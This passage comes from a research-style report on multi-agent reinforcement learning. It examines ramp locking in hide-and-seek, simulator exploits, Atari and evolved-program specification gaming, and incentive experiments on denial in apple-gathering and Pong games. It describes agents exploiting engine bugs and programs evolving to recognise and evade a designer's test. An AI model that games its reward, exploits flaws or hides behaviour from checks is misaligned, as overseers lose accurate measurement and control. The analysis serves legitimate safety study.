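The value of locking ramps depends on what the seekers do. In a made-up example, a lone hider has just enough preparation time to finish a shelter. If it locks both ramps first, it finishes late and the seekers see it for 12 steps, so its return is 132 − 12 = 120. If it leaves the ramps unlocked and a seeker uses one to get in after 60 steps, the seeker sees it for the other 84, so its return is 60 − 84 = −24. If it locks the ramps and a seeker first wastes time on one, the seeker sees it for only 8 steps, so its return is 136 − 8 = 128.

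Without discounting, the hider's return in each case is:

| | Seekers ignore the ramps | Seekers try to use a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Hider leaves the ramps unlocked | 144 | −24 |
| Hider locks both ramps | 120 | 128 |

The seekers' return is the negative of the hider's. Locking the ramps loses the hider 24 points against seekers that ignore them, because it wastes preparation time, but gains 152 points against seekers that use them.

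If seekers try a ramp in a fraction q of games, leaving the ramps unlocked is worth 144 − 168q on average and locking them is worth 120 + 8q. Locking is better when q is above 24/176, or about 14%. The training method should therefore discourage locking early on, when no seeker can use a ramp, and encourage it once enough seekers have learned to climb. The order of the stages is consistent with this.

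The table also shows what could happen once every hider has learned to lock the ramps. Seekers would then do slightly better by ignoring the ramps, so they should use them less often, which would make locking less worthwhile. The two sides balance when hiders lock the ramps in about 95% of games and seekers try one in about 14%. Locking would still be useful at this balance, because seekers would have good reason to use the ramps again if hiders stopped. An observer would therefore need to check whether a threat is rare because the denial works before calling the denial useless. Self-play need not settle at this balance, and how much each action really sets a team back is unknown.

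### What the researchers measured

Baker and colleagues ran the main experiment three times from different random starts and plotted each run and the average. Hiders locked more boxes during preparation when they began building shelters, and more again when they began locking unused boxes. Ramps moved more during the main phase once seekers had learned to use them.

The researchers warn that total movement can mislead because it leaves out direction. A ramp dragged to the edge and one dragged to a shelter can have the same total. They therefore also traced example games step by step. In these games, hiders locked the ramps in place before settling into a shelter some distance away.

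In the last stage, when hiders were defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures measure how well teams divided the work, not how reliably they locked ramps. On average, each member of a three-hider team locked less than half as many boxes as a lone hider. Games had at most nine boxes, so larger teams may have run out of boxes to lock.

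### Runs that never reached ramp locking

By default, each training update used a batch of 64,000 ten-step stretches of play. Agents also learned to lock ramps with batches of 32,000, but not with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. The paper describes the runs with those two smaller sizes as never converging, while OpenAI wrote that they did not reach ramp locking in the allotted number of episodes, so it is unclear whether longer training would have helped.

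Reducing the variety of training games also removed stages:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Varied | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | Varied | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | Varied | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | Varied | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the one-against-one games with varied boxes and no walls, hiders learned to run away while holding boxes as movable shields. Seekers cannot use a ramp to get over a moving shield, so the hiders had nothing to gain from locking ramps. This only weakly supports the idea that locking depends on ramp use, because the changes to the game may have made every complicated strategy harder to discover.

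Two other design choices slowed learning drastically: the minimum number of elongated boxes, and giving each agent its own lock instead of one the whole team could open. Ramp locking therefore depended on a fairly particular setup and a great deal of training. A researcher who trained a smaller version and saw no denial could not conclude that the incentive was missing.

### Denial in other versions of the game

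The most informative variant is a simpler arena with one ramp, two boxes and a room in one corner. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. Seekers still learned to climb into the room, and hiders still learned to take the ramp away, pulling it into the room during the preparation phase and then blocking the doors with boxes.

Hiders that could not lock the ramp made it unavailable by hiding it inside the room, so the behaviour does not depend on being able to lock it. This is hard to explain as a habit of locking whatever is nearby. However, the hiders still used locked boxes to seal the doors, and they received a penalty for taking objects out of the arena, so hiding the ramp in the room was one of few options.

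Another variant had five food pellets in the middle of the arena. Hiders could earn +1 per pellet at each step, but only near the food and only while the whole team was out of sight. They learned to lock the ramps at the boundary and build a shelter around the food. The amount they ate levelled off when seekers began using ramps and rose again as the hiders got better at defending against this. The hiders therefore also denied seekers the ramps when there was a second source of reward, although they still had to stay hidden to collect it.

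One version of the game had a single food pellet that reappeared elsewhere each time it was eaten. It had no ramps, so it could not test whether hiders would keep ramps from seekers. Hiders learned to build a shelter large enough to cover every place the pellet could appear. When the researchers enlarged that region to a quarter of the arena's width, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

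The last variant replaced hiding with food protection. Seekers earned +3 for each of 50 pellets they collected, and hiders received the negative of the seekers' reward. The researchers expected hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes.

This case is an example of denial, but hiders lost points whenever a seeker ate, so the reward directly favoured keeping food away from seekers. The hiders only had to discover the method, which was to take away the seekers' freedom to move. As evidence, this case should be kept separate from the ramps, where the reward depended only on who could see whom.

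### What the designers supplied

The main experiment and the simpler arena are good evidence that agents can learn to deny opponents tools because doing so improves their results, even without a direct reward for it. Locking appeared soon after seekers learned to use ramps, and hiders removed the ramp by other means when they couldn't lock it. How far this applies beyond hide-and-seek is less certain, because several features of the game made denial unusually easy to learn.

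Because locking is one of the agent's three basic actions, an untrained agent that wanders past a ramp will sometimes lock it by chance, which gives training something to reinforce. The other team also cannot undo the lock. If seekers could open it in twenty steps, locking would only delay them, and hiders might do better to use the preparation time on the shelter.

The hiders also meet no resistance, because for 96 steps the seekers can neither defend the ramps nor lock them for their own use. There are only two ramps, so a hider can remove both and still have time to build. Small teams had trouble when there were up to nine boxes to lock, which suggests that denial would be much less attractive in a world with many useful objects.

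The teams' interests are also almost perfectly opposed. Apart from the penalty for leaving the arena, every point one team gains is a point the other loses, so anything that hurts the seekers' chances helps the hiders. If both teams sometimes needed a ramp to reach something they could share, locking it would also hurt the hiders. None of the variants gave the teams a shared interest like this, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents treat others whose interests partly match their own.

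### Who has reproduced it

The closest reproduction is in *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processor cores. The reproduction used the same environment settings, network design and training settings as the original. *SRL* reports that its agents went through the same first four stages, from chasing to ramp locking, and reached ramp locking up to five times faster.

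They also doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the episode. Hiders then had more ground to cover in the same preparation time, which should make ramps harder to fetch. The agents still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long with the same computing power. The team tracked progress by counting the ramps locked during preparation, which measures the behaviour more directly than the original percentages for boxes.

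In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a small arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp that agents could lock. Their method often starts practice games from positions from earlier play where the predicted return is changing quickly or is uncertain, instead of always starting from the beginning. The agents went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

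Chen and colleagues also report that play converged to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If so, defending against the ramp is part of good strategy in that arena rather than a leftover from training, and we should expect any competent hider to do it, whatever its other traits.

Yi Wu, one of the original authors, worked on both of these reproductions, so they are not fully independent. They still show that the result holds with a new training system and with a different way of choosing practice games.

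*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) changes the original game despite its title. Its agents fly, so the researchers left out the ramps. They report that seekers chased and hiders built shelters, and they count ramp use as achieved because the seekers learned to fly through the windows into the hiders' rooms. They also planned a reward for each door or window a hider closed, so blocking an entrance in their game can't confirm that agents learn denial without being directly rewarded for it.

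*AgentGarten* (2026) uses pretrained foundation models as hide-and-seek agents. After each round, they write lessons in "playbooks" for later agents. The agents used ramps and built shelters within a handful of games, while agents trained from scratch took millions of episodes. But the models' pretraining had already covered tools and may have included accounts of the original experiment, so their strategies are poor evidence about what reward alone can teach.

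Faster simulation could provide the additional runs that the ramp case still lacks. Shacklett and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run on a single graphics card at 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times faster than OpenAI's released version. They say the full sequence of strategies takes 115 billion steps, or roughly 480 million episodes, and estimate that one card could complete it in about a day and a half. They projected that time from the simulator's speed rather than measuring it in a finished training run. If the estimate holds, thirty runs would take one card about 45 days, and researchers could report how often hiders learn to lock ramps and how much that varies between runs.

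## Telling an engine bug from a strategy

In hide-and-seek, seekers learned to ride boxes across the arena and hiders learned to lock ramps, and both behaviours look ingenious in a recording. Locking a ramp helps wherever opponents need the ramp and can't undo the lock, so agents might learn something similar in another game with those conditions. Riding a box, however, is an engine exploit that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. It shows that training searched the simulator thoroughly, but it is poor evidence of what agents would do anywhere else.

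Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that satisfy a badly written objective from agents that break the intended limits of their environment. The CoastRunners boat is an example of the first kind, and reading the reward is enough to spot such cases. An engine exploit can appear even when the reward is sensible, so finding one requires different checks.

### What the hide-and-seek agents exploited

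In the simulator, agents move by applying a force to themselves. On the floor, this force stands in for legs or wheels pushing against the ground, but Baker and colleagues explain that agents can also apply it when they are off the ground. An agent that stands on a box while gripping it can therefore push itself along and take the box with it. A person standing on a crate can't slide it across a room by pulling on its handles, because their feet push the crate back as hard as their hands pull it forward.

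Dragging the box to a ramp, climbing on and gripping it are ordinary moves, so only the ride depends on this quirk.

Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, lists three other exploits:

- Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run with it endlessly.
- Hiders abused the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area.
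- Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward.

Endless running, in which agents run far away behind a shield, is a reasonable way to hide in an open field, and it broke no law of physics. The designers wanted the game to stay inside a square, but the reward didn't include that constraint until they added a penalty.

Hiders removing ramps through contact physics matters more for judging denial, because it has the same effect as locking them. An observer who counted the ramps seekers could still use would record a denial in both cases. The hiders' aim was also the same, but locking was an action the designers had supplied, while removal used a fault in the simulation.

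The hiders defended against surfing by locking every unused box. This is an ordinary use of the lock, but they had a strong reason to do it only because seekers could surf, so a legitimate strategy can depend on another agent's exploit.

### A crash and two ways to farm points

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs, which a computer produces by repeatedly copying the best candidates with small random changes. One account comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose very distant squares. It won many games by opening with a distant move, because opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and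 crashed, which forfeited the match.

Storing every square of a 100,000-by-100,000 board at one byte each takes 10 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stores only the occupied squares needs just one more entry for a distant move. The distant move was a form of opponent denial because it left opponents without usable memory, but it worked only against programs that stored every square.

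Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved networks to play Atari games. In each round they made 798 altered copies of a network, scored each by the points it earned, however it earned them, and combined the best 50. This was not reinforcement learning as this report defines it.

Two of their agents behaved oddly in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. One stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it off and died.

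The other agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. But the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions.

Accounts of the baiting disagree on whether it used a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life with each jump and earned it back with the points for killing the enemy. Lehman and colleagues call it a known bug in which the game does not count the death as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers. If the agent did lose a life with each jump, it was making a trade that the game's bonus rules allow; otherwise, it was using a bug. Checking the number of lives immediately after a jump could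 settle this.

Either way, the agent could keep playing until the time limit, so its behavior meets the definition of termination avoidance even though its character kept dying. But its reward was based on points, so this case is not evidence that outcome rewards lead agents to prolong games.

### Would the designers call the move legal?

This test needs only the rules and, ideally, someone who wrote them. A behaviour looks more like a strategy if the designers supplied the action for roughly that use, as they did with the lock, and less like one if they would remove the behaviour on seeing it. In the video game NERO, players built walls to teach evolving robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues report that the developers closed this loophole, which came from a little-known bug in the game engine.

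It helps to ask about each step of the behaviour separately. A designer who approves of agents gripping boxes and climbing on them might approve of surfing too, unless someone points out that the agent rides the box while it moves.

Surprise is poor evidence that a strategy exploits a bug. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players thought the person placing its stones might have made a mistake, David Silver of DeepMind recalls in the account by Dharna and colleagues. The move was legal and very good. In another case, researchers used an evolutionary program to find gaits for a six-legged robot that kept its feet on the ground for various shares of the time. They assumed that 0% was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Similarly, the hide-and-seek strategies aren't exploits just because they surprised the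 team at OpenAI.

The rules may also permit something the designers would object to. In five-in-a-row on an infinite board, placing a piece far from the others is legal, but tournament organizers would not want the memory crashes this can cause to decide the result.

Sometimes the designer who knows the code isn't available. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade machine, said the blinking platforms "certainly" didn't look right, but the agent had played a later version whose code he did not know.

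### Does it survive a patch and retraining?

If a behaviour depends on a bug, fixing the bug and training new agents should remove the behaviour but leave other ways to do the task. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, found that some could knock two body parts together at the corners and shoot into the air. After he patched the faults in his simulator, later creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed its physics. In NERO, the robots went around the walls after the developers fixed the engine.

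The agent has to be retrained in the patched game, because an already trained agent will probably fail there at first whether its old behaviour was an exploit or a strategy that the patch happened to disturb. Retraining also has to last long enough that the behaviour could reappear. Surfing took about 380 million episodes to appear, so its absence after 200 million would not show that the patch had worked.

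A patch can remove one exploit and leave room for another. In a project to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, an evolutionary program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, and the program produced results that looked excellent but broke a different physical law. So if a behaviour returns after a patch, an observer needs to check whether the agent is producing it by the same method.

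Charles Ofria met a similar problem with evolving computer programs that copied themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Ofria then randomised the inputs. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and some programs evolved to perform them only part of the time. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

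Ofria's procedure deleted programs that revealed their speed and kept the others, so it selected directly for hiding that speed. Calling the behavior instrumental would therefore be a mistake, even though it looks like termination avoidance and survived a patch.

The patch test can also make a legitimate behaviour look like an exploit. If OpenAI had fixed the movement rule, hiders would have had much less reason to lock spare boxes. This locking might have disappeared along with surfing, even though the lock worked as intended.

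Changing the reward is a different intervention from fixing the program. The penalty for straying outside the arena made running away less rewarding but still possible. If hiders stop running away, it is because the reward changed, and this doesn't show whether the behaviour relied on a bug.

Even when hiders in the simpler arena couldn't lock the ramp, they still kept it from seekers, so ramp denial has already passed something close to a patch test.

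### Does it survive a different engine or time step?

A physics engine calculates motion in short steps, and the errors in each step can give an agent free energy. Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during a step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the simplest version of this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. In reality the energy would stay the same. The error after one simulated second depends heavily on speed and step length:

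| Oscillation speed ω | Step length h | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 s | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 s | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.001 s | 1.11 |

Fast motion gains far more energy than slow motion, and a shorter time step removes most of the gain. This fits Sims's observation that creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

Agents can even influence the step length. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computing time. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer steps let them sink slightly into the ground before the simulator detected the overlap. The force that pushed them back out sent them drifting across the floor.

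If an effect shrinks as the simulation's time steps get shorter, it probably comes from numerical error. If a behaviour reappears in an engine that other people wrote independently, that is good evidence of a strategy. But box surfing would persist with shorter time steps, because it comes from the rule that lets agents push themselves while off the ground, and shorter steps would apply that rule more precisely. It would also reappear in a new engine if the programmers copied the rule.

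Legitimate strategies can fail the same tests. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two electrical signals apart, but only on one particular chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. The circuit broke no rule and relied on real physics. In Breakout, Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved an agent that tunnelled through one side of the wall, a well-known good strategy, but it quickly lost from some starting positions. Exploiting the Q\*bert scoring bug was similarly unreliable, so fragility doesn't show whether a behaviour is a bug or a strategy.

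A rebuilt game may also differ from the original in undocumented ways. Kamal and colleagues warn that changing gravity or the force applied to an agent can alter its behaviour, and they complain that they had little information on settings such as gravity, collisions and the time step.

The existing hide-and-seek reproductions leave it mostly unclear whether the strategies survive a move to another physics engine. *SRL* kept the original environment, so its ramp locking is not new evidence about the physics. *AgentGarten* uses a different environment, but its pretrained agents may have already learned the strategies. Its design could still allow cleaner tests, because it separates the engine that calculates what happens from the program that draws what agents see, and several engines can share the same drawing program. Researchers could change the physics while keeping the agent's view much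 the same, which would remove one common reason for a port to fail.

### Does it depend on what the opponent needs?

Denying an opponent a resource should help an agent only if the opponent needs that resource. To test whether a behaviour is denial, researchers can retrain the agent against opponents that don't need the resource and see whether the behaviour becomes less common. If hiders stop locking ramps when seekers can't climb, they were probably locking them to keep seekers out. If they lock just as many, the locking may be a habit or may help in some other way. The Q\*bert scoring trick would earn points whatever the enemies needed, so it isn't a strategy against them.

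This test shows what a behaviour is for, but not whether the method is legitimate. Hiders that removed ramps through contact physics would pass it, because they too should stop removing them when seekers no longer use ramps. The five-in-a-row player would also pass, because a distant opening move wastes a turn against programs that store only occupied squares, and further evolution should eliminate it.

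The five-in-a-row case shows why the need has to be part of the game. Every program needs memory to run, but a person playing on paper could easily answer the distant move. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the rules and layout make a ramp useful to a seeker, whatever software controls the seeker.

A behaviour that ignores the opponent's needs isn't necessarily an exploit either, because building a shelter or mining minerals can help against many kinds of opponent. The test is useful only for checking a claim that the agent is denying its opponent something.

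### Looking for exploits automatically

Watching recordings is slow, so unusual numbers are a useful first clue. When Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store. The computer recorded these as zero, so a violent stop looked perfectly gentle. A suspicious result can also be correct, though. Babak Hodjat's system once solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed like too few rules. His team expected to find a fault, but they tested every possible case and the solution was correct in all of them.

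Known quirks are easier to catch because a program can check for them. It could detect box surfing, for example, by flagging every step on which an agent moves a box while standing on it, but it would miss exploits that nobody had thought of.

AgentGarten automates part of this work before training starts. A coding agent builds each world, runs trial episodes, checks contacts and collisions in the engine, and repairs problems such as unsupported objects. These checks would probably miss surfing, because the movement rule can be wrong even when every object is in a sensible place.

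### Whether there is a dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argue that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from desirable ones like Move 37 to undesirable ones like a robot arm that flips a block over instead of stacking it. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". We can roughly check that view against the cases here, but most of the entries below on patches and new engines are predictions because few of these tests have published results.

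| Case | Legal move? | After a patch | In another engine | Takes something the opponent needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking ramps | Yes | No bug to fix; hiders hid the ramp when they couldn't lock it | Should survive if ramps still work | Yes |
| Removing ramps through contact physics | No | Method should go, denial may remain | Method probably fails | Yes |
| Surfing on boxes | The ride is not | Should disappear | Fails unless the movement rule is the same | No |
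| Locking unused boxes | Yes | Should fade if surfing goes | Depends on surfing | Yes |
| Distant five-in-a-row move | Yes, under the rules | Should disappear | Fails against programs that store boards differently | Yes, but only computer memory |
| Q\*bert baiting | Disputed | Depends on whether a life is lost | Depends on the same detail | No |
| Q\*bert scoring trick | Almost certainly not | Should disappear | Davis doubted the arcade version would do it | No |

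No single column separates bugs from strategies in all seven cases, which supports the view of Krakovna and colleagues. Whether a behavior counts as a bug also depends on the purpose of the experiment. OpenAI counted surfing among its six stages because it was studying how competition produces new strategies. An engineer using the same simulator to train a warehouse robot would treat surfing as a fault.

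But the individual questions are much less subjective than the overall label. Anyone can check whether the agent loses a life when it dies in Q\*bert, or whether surfing still works after a change to the movement rule. Someone using a case as evidence of denial can often rely on those answers without deciding whether the agent cheated. Removing ramps through contact physics is decent evidence that hiders learn to take tools from seekers. It may even be better evidence than locking in one respect, because the designers did not supply the method, but it is poor evidence that another agent would do it the same way.

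Krakovna and colleagues also warn against dismissing simulator bugs as irrelevant to the real world. They describe the underlying problem as a false design assumption, such as assuming that a traffic system's routing software has no security holes. An agent trained to improve traffic might find one. Box surfing itself won't carry over to a road network, but several training methods have produced exploits in swimming creatures, Atari games and hide-and-seek, so another optimiser could well find flaws in the traffic software.

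## Changing the incentives to see whether hoarding and denial follow

A sceptic can think the case shows very little even while accepting that hiders lock ramps, that the reward function has no term for ramps and that the lock is not a bug. The designers supplied the ramps, the lock and the time to use it, and training then produced a winning strategy, as it tends to in any game. If a rat learns to turn left in a maze because the cheese is on the left, nobody concludes that rats have a drive to turn left. On this view, each well-known case of hoarding or denial reflects the rules of one game, and similar agents would share, or ignore each other, if the rules rewarded that.

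The objection combines two claims. The first is that the reward function directly rewards the behaviour, as it did with OpenAI Five's denies, and anyone can check this by reading the function. The second is that the rules make the behaviour the best way to earn a reward that doesn't include it. Researchers can test the second claim by changing the rules to make the behaviour more or less useful, then training new agents with the same learning method and reward. If denial rises and falls with its usefulness, the sceptic is right about the cause, but the behaviour could still matter a good deal.

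### Apples and a time-out beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment of this kind with a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a fixed time. Removing a rival doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

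The researchers varied how long apples take to grow back and how long a tagged player stays out, but kept the learning method the same. Each agent had its own small neural network and trained with DQN for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

A made-up version shows what the rules favour. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.5 apples per step, and two agents split the supply evenly when there isn't enough for both. Tagging the rival takes ten steps of chasing and aiming, during which the tagger picks nothing. The table gives the change in each player's apples compared with leaving the rival alone:

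| Apples supplied per step | Time-out | Tagger | Rival | Tagger minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 25 steps | +1.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
| 1 | 5 steps | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 25 steps | −5 | −12.5 | +7.5 |

Tagging increases the tagger's harvest if apples are scarce and the time-out lasts longer than the ten steps spent aiming. It never does so when apples are plentiful, however long the time-out, because the tagger was already picking as fast as it could.

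The trained agents broadly followed this pattern. They became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents used the beam, they almost always used it more.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the cost of conflict. The term is easy to misread because the player who gets hit serves the time-out, so lengthening it makes tagging more attractive to the player who fires. The tagger loses only the time it could have spent picking apples. A useful further experiment would deduct, say, half an apple from the tagger's reward for each shot.

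Their measure of aggression, the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play, may also be flawed. If the count includes shots fired while the rival was out, longer time-outs would raise the rate even if the agent fired no more often. An agent that fires on 5% of all steps would score 5% if its rival never left and 10% if the rival was out half the time. This problem is less likely to affect the result for apple supply, because the researchers could change the supply while keeping the time-out fixed.

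### What the learner adds

The researchers also kept the game fixed and varied how much the agents discounted future rewards. Agents that discounted less tagged more, which makes sense because the benefit of tagging comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now, but with 0.9 it is worth only 0.07. Where apples were very plentiful, though, even the agents that discounted least did not learn to tag.

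Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it requires a larger network. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience tagged less, probably because the extra experience helped them learn to dodge.

In Wolfpack, the other game in the paper, the same learning method produced agents that waited for a partner instead of driving a rival away. Two agents hunt a prey, and a capture can earn a larger reward when both are nearby. Larger networks hunted alone less often because coordinating with a partner was the harder skill, so greater capability did not always make agents more hostile. Agents also hunted together more when the researchers increased the bonus for a joint capture or widened the area in which both agents collected it.

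In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues also took peaceful policies trained with plenty of apples and aggressive ones trained with few, and played them against each other. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma: each agent did better with the aggressive policy whatever the other played, but two aggressive agents got less reward than two peaceful ones. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Learning to deny can be each agent's best response and still leave both with less reward, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

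### An orchard that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing a new apple if five or more apples are close to it, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. With none nearby the chance is zero, so a patch picked clean stays empty until the next episode.

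The agents again trained with DQN. Apples were the only source of reward, and a single hit from the beam removed a player for 25 steps. On a small map, an agent playing alone learned a near-optimal policy, picking apples at a rate that let them keep growing back. So a fixed tendency to grab everything in reach does not explain why groups of agents stripped the orchard.

A group on a larger map went through three phases:

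1. For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. Agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it.
2. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode.
3. From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that tagging a rival could save scarce apples for themselves. They later tagged in conditions of greater and greater abundance. The total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level, because players in time-out pick nothing and the apples had a chance to grow back.

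This sequence is evidence about incentives even though the rules stayed the same throughout. The agents' own harvesting made apples scarce, which made tagging useful. The agents had stopped using the beam while it was useless, and they resumed once it became useful.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and these agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. The comparison shows that, in this game, denial through tagging partly protected the apples from depletion by the group. It can't explain why agents learned to tag, because removing the beam removed their only means of denial.

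By late in training, tagging had become the better choice for each agent regardless of how many others did it. The group would have collected the most if seven of the players had not tagged. As in Gathering, each agent's incentive led to more denial than was good for the group.

### Territory and walls

The researchers gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to see whether it would take over an area. It learned to hold a territory, using the beam to keep the others out. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other agents and collected more apples. The apples inside its territory generally stayed healthy, while the other eleven agents stripped the rest of the map.

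This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom mean by acquiring resources than anything in the mining cases. The agent received no reward for holding land or for apples it left on the ground, and both were valuable only because they led to more apples later. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this kind of game to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. The lone tagger's behavior suggests that exclusion and restraint are connected, since restraint only benefits an agent that can keep others from eating the apples it leaves.

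Giving one agent a weapon that nobody else has is a large concession, however. In another experiment all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied the walls instead. They measured how unequally the agents shared the harvest, and whether the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes kept its lead:

| Map | Did the early leader keep its advantage? |
|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | For a while |
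| One entrance to each region, with apples growing faster in one region | Yes, the others never caught up |
| Three entrances to each region | No such advantage |
| No interior walls | No such advantage |

Except for the map with the richer region, these maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so the walls are the likely cause of the difference. A region with one door is easier to guard, and the first agent to learn to guard it took most of the reward. However, the results measure inequality, and one agent can earn more than the rest without shutting them out. Counting tags at each doorway would show how much of the gap came from exclusion. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer suite of such games, would be a convenient place to make that count because it includes rooms of apples that players can defend by zapping intruders.

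### Changing the reward in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball past each other. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) kept the rules but changed the reward for scoring. A player who missed the ball always received −1. The player who scored received anything from +1, as in the normal game, to −1, which punished both players whenever either missed the ball. Each player learned with its own deep Q-network (DQN), and each trained pair then played ten games.

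Their experiment also tests termination avoidance, because players can delay the end of a point by keeping a rally going or by refusing to serve. The last column of the table, calculated from the rewards, gives the share of points a server must win for serving to be worth more than never starting the point, ignoring discounting.

| Reward for scoring | Average hits per point | Average frames before the serve | Share of points the server must win |
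|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 114 | 50% |
| +0.75 | 7.58 | 129 | 57% |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 148 | 67% |
| +0.25 | 4.49 | 276 | 80% |
| 0 | 4.31 | 408 | 100% |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 449 | Never worth it |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 433 | Never worth it |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 592 | Never worth it |
| −1 | 654.66 | 393 | Never worth it |

When the reward for scoring was zero or negative, agents stopped choosing to serve. Random exploration still restarted the game after a little over 400 frames on average, which is about the delay shown in the table for those agents. The behaviour resembles that of the Atari Tennis agents that would not serve, but here the researchers could turn it on and off by changing one number.

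Rally length changed less consistently. The ball crossed about seven times per point at +1 and about 655 times at −1. In some exchanges at −1, both paddles moved to the top edge, where random movements could only push them one way, and hit the ball straight back and forth. Other exchanges ended much sooner, so the spread in crossings at −1 is nearly as large as the average.

Between 0 and −0.5, neither player had anything to gain from scoring, so endless rallies would have been best for both. Yet agents averaged no more than about six hits per point. Testing only −0.5 might have led a researcher to conclude that the reward doesn't affect rally length. The statistics seem to come from one trained pair per setting, and if so, some of the dips may be due to chance.

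Incentives predicted the direction of the change well, but not the reward at which it would happen. Evenly matched players win about half their points, so by the last column they had no incentive to serve once the reward for scoring fell below +1. Yet they still served fairly promptly at +0.5. Tampuu and colleagues found that the competitive networks predicted returns near +0.5 in most situations, when the realistic figure for equal players is about zero. Such overestimates would explain the prompt serving. The researchers suspect that better predictions would have produced cooperation at higher rewards for scoring too.

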